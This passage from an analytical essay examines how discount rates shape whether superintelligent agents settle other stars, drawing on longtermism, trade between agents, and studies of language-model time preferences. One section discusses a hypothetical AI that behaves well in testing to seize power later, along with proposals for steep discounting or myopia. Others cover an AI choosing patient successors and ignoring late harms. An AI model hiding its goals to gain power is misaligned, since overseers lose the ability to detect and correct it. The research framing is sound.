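PhilGoetz's figures don't support this for people who think at human speed. In the post, he puts only 3.3% of the total value after the first ten years, but his integral gives 3.3% for the first ten years and 96.7% for everything later, with the most weight near year 29. His conclusion fits only his second case, in which people live through 100 subjective years in each calendar year and discount by subjective time. In that case, all but a fraction of about 2 × 10^(-27) of the value falls within the first ten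 years.

### Every colony faces the same choice

Settlement can continue beyond a reach of 30 light years, because the reach only shows which part of an expansion matters most to the agent. Whether to launch a particular probe depends on the break-even rule, with the agent's own discount rate, ρ, in place of growth at home. The rule's only other inputs are the yearly return on each unit of resources used, y, and the delay, T, so the date and the distance from the original home don't affect the choice. A colony with a similar star, similar neighbours and the same constant discount rate therefore faces the same choice as its founder did, and a rate low enough for the first launch is low enough for all later ones. Bostrom's argument about launches at later dates applies equally to launches from further out.

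The rule also gives the longest delay that an agent will accept:

T = ln(y/ρ) / ρ

In the next table, the return is still 10^16 units a year, travel is at a tenth of light speed, building takes ten years, and nothing has to be sent back.

| Discount rate | Reach of the agent's concern | Longest gap worth crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 300 light years | 4,400 light years |
| 1% | 30 | 410 |
| 10% | 3 | 38 |
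| 50% | 0.6 | 6.5 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 2.7 |

At a discount rate of 10% a year, the agent's concern peaks at 3 light years, short of the nearest star. A star 38 light years away would still be worth sending a probe to, because a tiny share of a star's output is worth far more than a few tonnes of machinery. Each colony would send probes only to its neighbours, and the Galaxy would fill up without anyone having planned it. If a typical hop is 5 light years and takes 60 years including construction, the colonies could cross the Galaxy's 100,000 light years in 20,000 hops, or about 1.2 million years. The founder's discount factor for the last colony would be around 10^(-52,000).

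A steep discount rate limits how wide a gap an expansion can cross, but not its total size. At 50% a year, the widest gap it can cross is 6.5 light years, or about 5 if the target star gives off only a thousandth of the Sun's light. An expansion could continue through the Sun's neighbourhood at that discount rate, though it might stall where stars are sparse.

The gap between large galaxies is much harder to cross than the gaps between stars. Andromeda is 2.5 million light years away. Even if one probe could eventually settle all its stars, the trip at a tenth of light speed would be worthwhile only at a discount rate below about 0.0003% a year. A probe to the nearest Sun-like star is worthwhile at any rate up to about 70%. At rates between those two, a civilisation would fill its own galaxy and mostly stop at the edge.

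The argument holds even for a colony that works only for its founder. The colony could send home the energy it would spend on a probe, but that energy would face the same long trip home as any resources the probe gains. The trip therefore delays both equally, and only the extra hop beyond the colony affects the decision.

Other changes would make the argument fail. If the founder valued nothing after a certain date, colonies further out would have less time left, and expansion would end when no probe could produce anything of value before that date. If the discount rate followed subjective time, it would get steeper wherever a colony installed faster computers, and that colony might never launch a probe. Colonies might also fail to inherit the rate. Random changes to it would stop some lineages and push others further, so lineages with lower rates would tend to hold the stars at the edge.

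### When the rate is a risk instead of a preference

The same mathematics appears in a debate about how much people today should do for the far future. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2019) compares cubic growth from space settlement with a constant yearly chance that the effect of a present choice disappears.

In his example, a philanthropist can spend $1 million on making human extinction less likely. The money raises the chance that a civilisation exists 1,000 years from now by a small amount p. After that, what Tarsney calls "exogenous nullifying events" can cancel the difference. A catastrophe might destroy the civilisation anyway. Or if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place. If such events happen at a rate r, the chance that the difference lasts t years is e^(-rt), the form that any constant hazard takes. With settlement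 starting at once, the expected value of the spending is

p × ∫ (v_e + v_s × n(t)) × e^(-rt) dt

where v_e is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth, v_s is the yearly value it adds at each settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by year t. The exponential eventually outweighs the cubic growth at any positive r, however small, so the total is always finite.

The alternative is to spend the $1 million on public health in poor countries, which would add 10,000 years of healthy life according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the work. Tarsney deliberately chose a very low p of 2 × 10^(-14). In the 2023 published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, settlement spreads at a tenth of light speed, and preventing extinction is the better choice if r is below about 0.0135% a year. At that rate, the reach formula puts the most weight near year 22,000,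 when settlers would have travelled about 2,200 light years. Starting settlement 500 years later lowers the critical rate only to 0.0133%.

Tarsney calls r both the most consequential input, because of the fourth power, and the hardest to estimate. The most pessimistic academic estimate of near-term risk he found is Martin Rees's, which gives humanity an even chance of surviving the century. That works out at 0.7% a year, high enough to favour the health programmes at Tarsney's very low p. But another estimate he cites implies a p of at least 10^(-7), five million times higher. Preventing extinction would then be the better choice at any r below about 10% a year, even if humanity never left Earth and its population were ten billion.

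Settling space would not make an impatient superintelligence more patient, but it might well lower r, the catastrophe rate that Tarsney's philanthropist faces. This is because a disaster that destroys one planet or star system leaves the others alone. A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects the catastrophe rate to approach zero within a few centuries, partly for this reason. Tarsney keeps r constant as a cautious assumption. He points out that nobody 200 years ago could have imagined the dangers that worry people most today, so our difficulty in imagining threats to an interstellar civilisation is only weak evidence that it would be safe.

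A person can also be unsure about r, and the fourth power greatly magnifies the effect. In the earlier case, there was a 90% chance that the risk is 1% a year and a 10% chance that it is 0.01%. With cubic growth, the lower rate accounts for all but about one part in ten million of the expected value. Anyone who maximises expected value would therefore plan almost entirely for the safer world. Tarsney finds this troubling, because the case for the far future may then depend on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. A superintelligence that simply cares less about later years, and knows its own discount rate, wouldn't have this problem.

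### Buying what impatient agents ignore

If an impatient superintelligence has patient neighbours, both can gain from trade. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) lists different rates of pure time preference among the reasons that groups would still trade in a technologically advanced society. Another is that some groups might value resources in the solar system more than those in distant galaxies. In its main example, most people turn the Milky Way into a fairly conventional utopia and a smaller group that wants as much wellbeing as possible takes all the other reachable galaxies, so each side gets nearly everything it wants.

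With steep discounting, the patient side gives up very little in such bargains. Suppose an impatient agent owns a Sun-like star and discounts at 50% a year. All the star's future output is worth only two years of output to it now, and everything after year 20 is worth just 48 minutes. A patient neighbour could hand over energy equal to an hour of the star's output today and own the star from year 20 onwards, for billions of years. If the star were 100 light years away and nobody had settled it yet, the impatient agent would sell its claim to the star for less than a joule.

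The price would be this low only if the star's fuel lasts, and an impatient owner has a strong reason to use it up quickly. At a discount rate of just 1% a year, spreading a star's fuel evenly over ten billion years is worth about a hundred-millionth as much as using it all at once. An owner with machines that could consume the star within a few years would therefore demand far more to leave it alone. Cowen (2007) reports that many economists think the problem of providing for the future largely solves itself, partly because people can trade durable assets. A star counts as a durable asset only if its owner can't burn it before a buyer can make an offer.

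Patient agents might not need to buy anything, because an empty star has no owner to pay and an impatient agent would spend almost nothing to keep others away from it. The impatient agent would also do little to protect itself against slow threats. At 50% a year, losing everything in year 40 would reduce the value it places on its whole future by only two billionths, so it wouldn't spend more than that share of its wealth to prevent the loss. Patient rivals could settle the surrounding stars and outgrow it long before it had any reason to respond. Clemmensen's single controller avoids this only because it has no rivals within reach.

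Forethought also explains that trade would fail between two groups that don't discount at all and each want to use every galaxy in their own way, because neither has much to offer the other. Threats could be worse than a lack of trade. An impatient agent could threaten to wreck stars it has no use for unless patient agents pay it now. Forethought warns that if bad outcomes weigh much more than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value.

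### Impatience by design

Some people have suggested deliberately giving an AI a steep discount rate. Two LessWrong posts, *Can time preferences make AI safe?* and *Two stupid AI alignment ideas*, start from the worry that an AI with bad goals might behave well during testing and seize power later.

The second post describes a machine that wants paperclips. During a test, it can steal some material and make ten extra ones, but its makers will switch it off. If it behaves, they will trust it, and a week later it can turn the Earth into 6 × 10^27 paperclips. A patient machine would wait. The post proposes making the machine discount future paperclips by about 35% an hour. After 168 hours, the 6 × 10^27 paperclips are worth only 0.0002 of a paperclip today, so the machine steals the material at once and reveals its goal.

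At a slightly lower rate of 30% an hour, the later paperclips would be worth about 57 paperclips today, so the machine would stay quiet. The author accepts that a machine able to take over sooner, or to convert more than the Earth, would need an even steeper rate to keep it from staying quiet. By the reach formula, a machine that discounts at 35% an hour cares most about what happens in the first seven hours. Even at light speed, it could expand only a little beyond Neptune in that time.

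*Can time preferences make AI safe?* instead proposes a cut-off, a set time after which the machine's utility is always zero, so a deception that pays off later is worth nothing to it. The post notes that researchers already discuss this general idea as myopia. A fixed cut-off would also stop expansion through space, since every colony would share the same deadline. If the cut-off moved forward each day, it would act more like a constant discount rate. An agent that always looked 100 years ahead could send probes up to about 9 light years at a tenth of light speed, and each of its colonies could do the same.

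### Would the machine keep its discount rate?

The proposal for a steep rate uses exponential discounting because a machine that can rewrite itself has no reason to change an exponential rate. But a machine that discounts the near future more steeply than the far future can foresee abandoning its own plans, so it would rewrite itself now to prevent that.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point about people in *Against discount rates*, arguing that any non-exponential discount curve forces them to "wage war" against their future selves. Lattimore and Hutter's agents, which tie their weights to particular dates, are an exception.

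However, a machine that is content with its own discount rate may not care whether its successors share it. A commenter on the 35% proposal pointed out that a machine that writes AI programs would accept a successor with no steep discounting, as long as the successor did the right things in its first five minutes. If a patient successor were slightly easier to write, the impatient machine would choose it. A civilisation could therefore start with an extremely impatient machine and end up with one that settles the Galaxy.

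Another commenter noted that the machine would be indifferent to every late consequence, including harmful ones. It would accept a plan that made a few paperclips now and destroyed the universe tomorrow. It wouldn't resist a plan to switch it off next week, which is part of the appeal, but it also wouldn't avoid irreparable damage. A third objection was that people want machines to plan ahead for them, so designers would have to remove the steep rate before using the machine for serious work.

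A superintelligence too impatient to settle other stars could still use everything nearby. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury, the area of solar collectors multiplies about 4 × 10^16 times in 31 years. At a discount rate of 100% a year, the discount factor for 31 years is about 3 × 10^(-14), so the first year of full output would still be worth over a thousand times as much as the starting equipment. The project is worth starting at any rate below about 123% a year.

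If the agent sent the same machines to a Sun-like star at a tenth of light speed, the delay would be 77 years, and the probe would break even at a discount rate of about 46%. An agent with a rate between 46% and 123% would therefore take Mercury apart but never send a probe. This is close to what Clemmensen described. Such an agent would be no less dangerous to people on Earth than a patient one. Machines that worked faster would widen this range of rates, because they would shorten the work at home but not the trip.

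### What language models choose

Researchers have recently begun to measure the time preferences of language models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models the deadline test that their main model had failed, and many of the others failed it too. To pass, a model had to choose the smaller payoff, which would arrive before the deadline. Only leading commercial models did so in 95% to 100% of cases, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and two versions of GPT-5.4. The smaller Claude models used a simple rule that broke down at longer deadlines.

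Researchers have also had trouble finding a stable discount rate in other tests. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. A person or machine with a consistent discount rate should choose to wait more often as the premium for waiting rises. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern.

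*EconEvals* (2025) calculates an implied annual interest rate for models whose choices are consistent enough. Each model chooses between $100 now and another sum after a delay of between one month and five years. However, the model is told that it is choosing for a user. A separate test gives the model the user's interest rate and checks whether the model can apply it. Doing well on this test shows that a model can follow instructions about time, whatever its own preference might be.

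Some models may only be imitating people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a model's explanation of its choice between 20 cents in four weeks and smaller sums sooner. The model wrote that it had no preference of its own and had used "a model of common human decision-making". That explanation may not describe what produced the choice, but a system trained on human writing could easily learn how impatient people usually are.

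Engineers can also change these choices directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern of numbers to a small model's internal activity while it was running. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Stronger settings made the model's writing worse. If a similar method worked on a superintelligence, its discount rate would depend partly on whoever controlled that setting.

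Even a reliable measurement of an agent's discount rate would be hard to apply to a decision about settling another star. Steve_Rayhawk, a critic of PhilGoetz, pointed out that an agent that cares less about later benefits can make the same near-term investments as a patient agent that follows market returns. Their investments would differ only when returns changed, for example when growth at home stopped.

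The shape of the discount curve matters too. The questionnaire behind the comparison with humans covers delays of up to about six months and assumes a curve that flattens over time. On that curve, a model that halves the value of a reward after 200 days would give a benefit 56.2 years away about 1% of its full value, enough to justify launching a probe that returns 10^16 times its cost every year. With a constant discount rate and the same 200-day half-life, the benefit would keep only about 10^(-31) of its value, and launching the probe would not be worthwhile. Over the questionnaire's six months, the two curves never differ by more than five percentage points.
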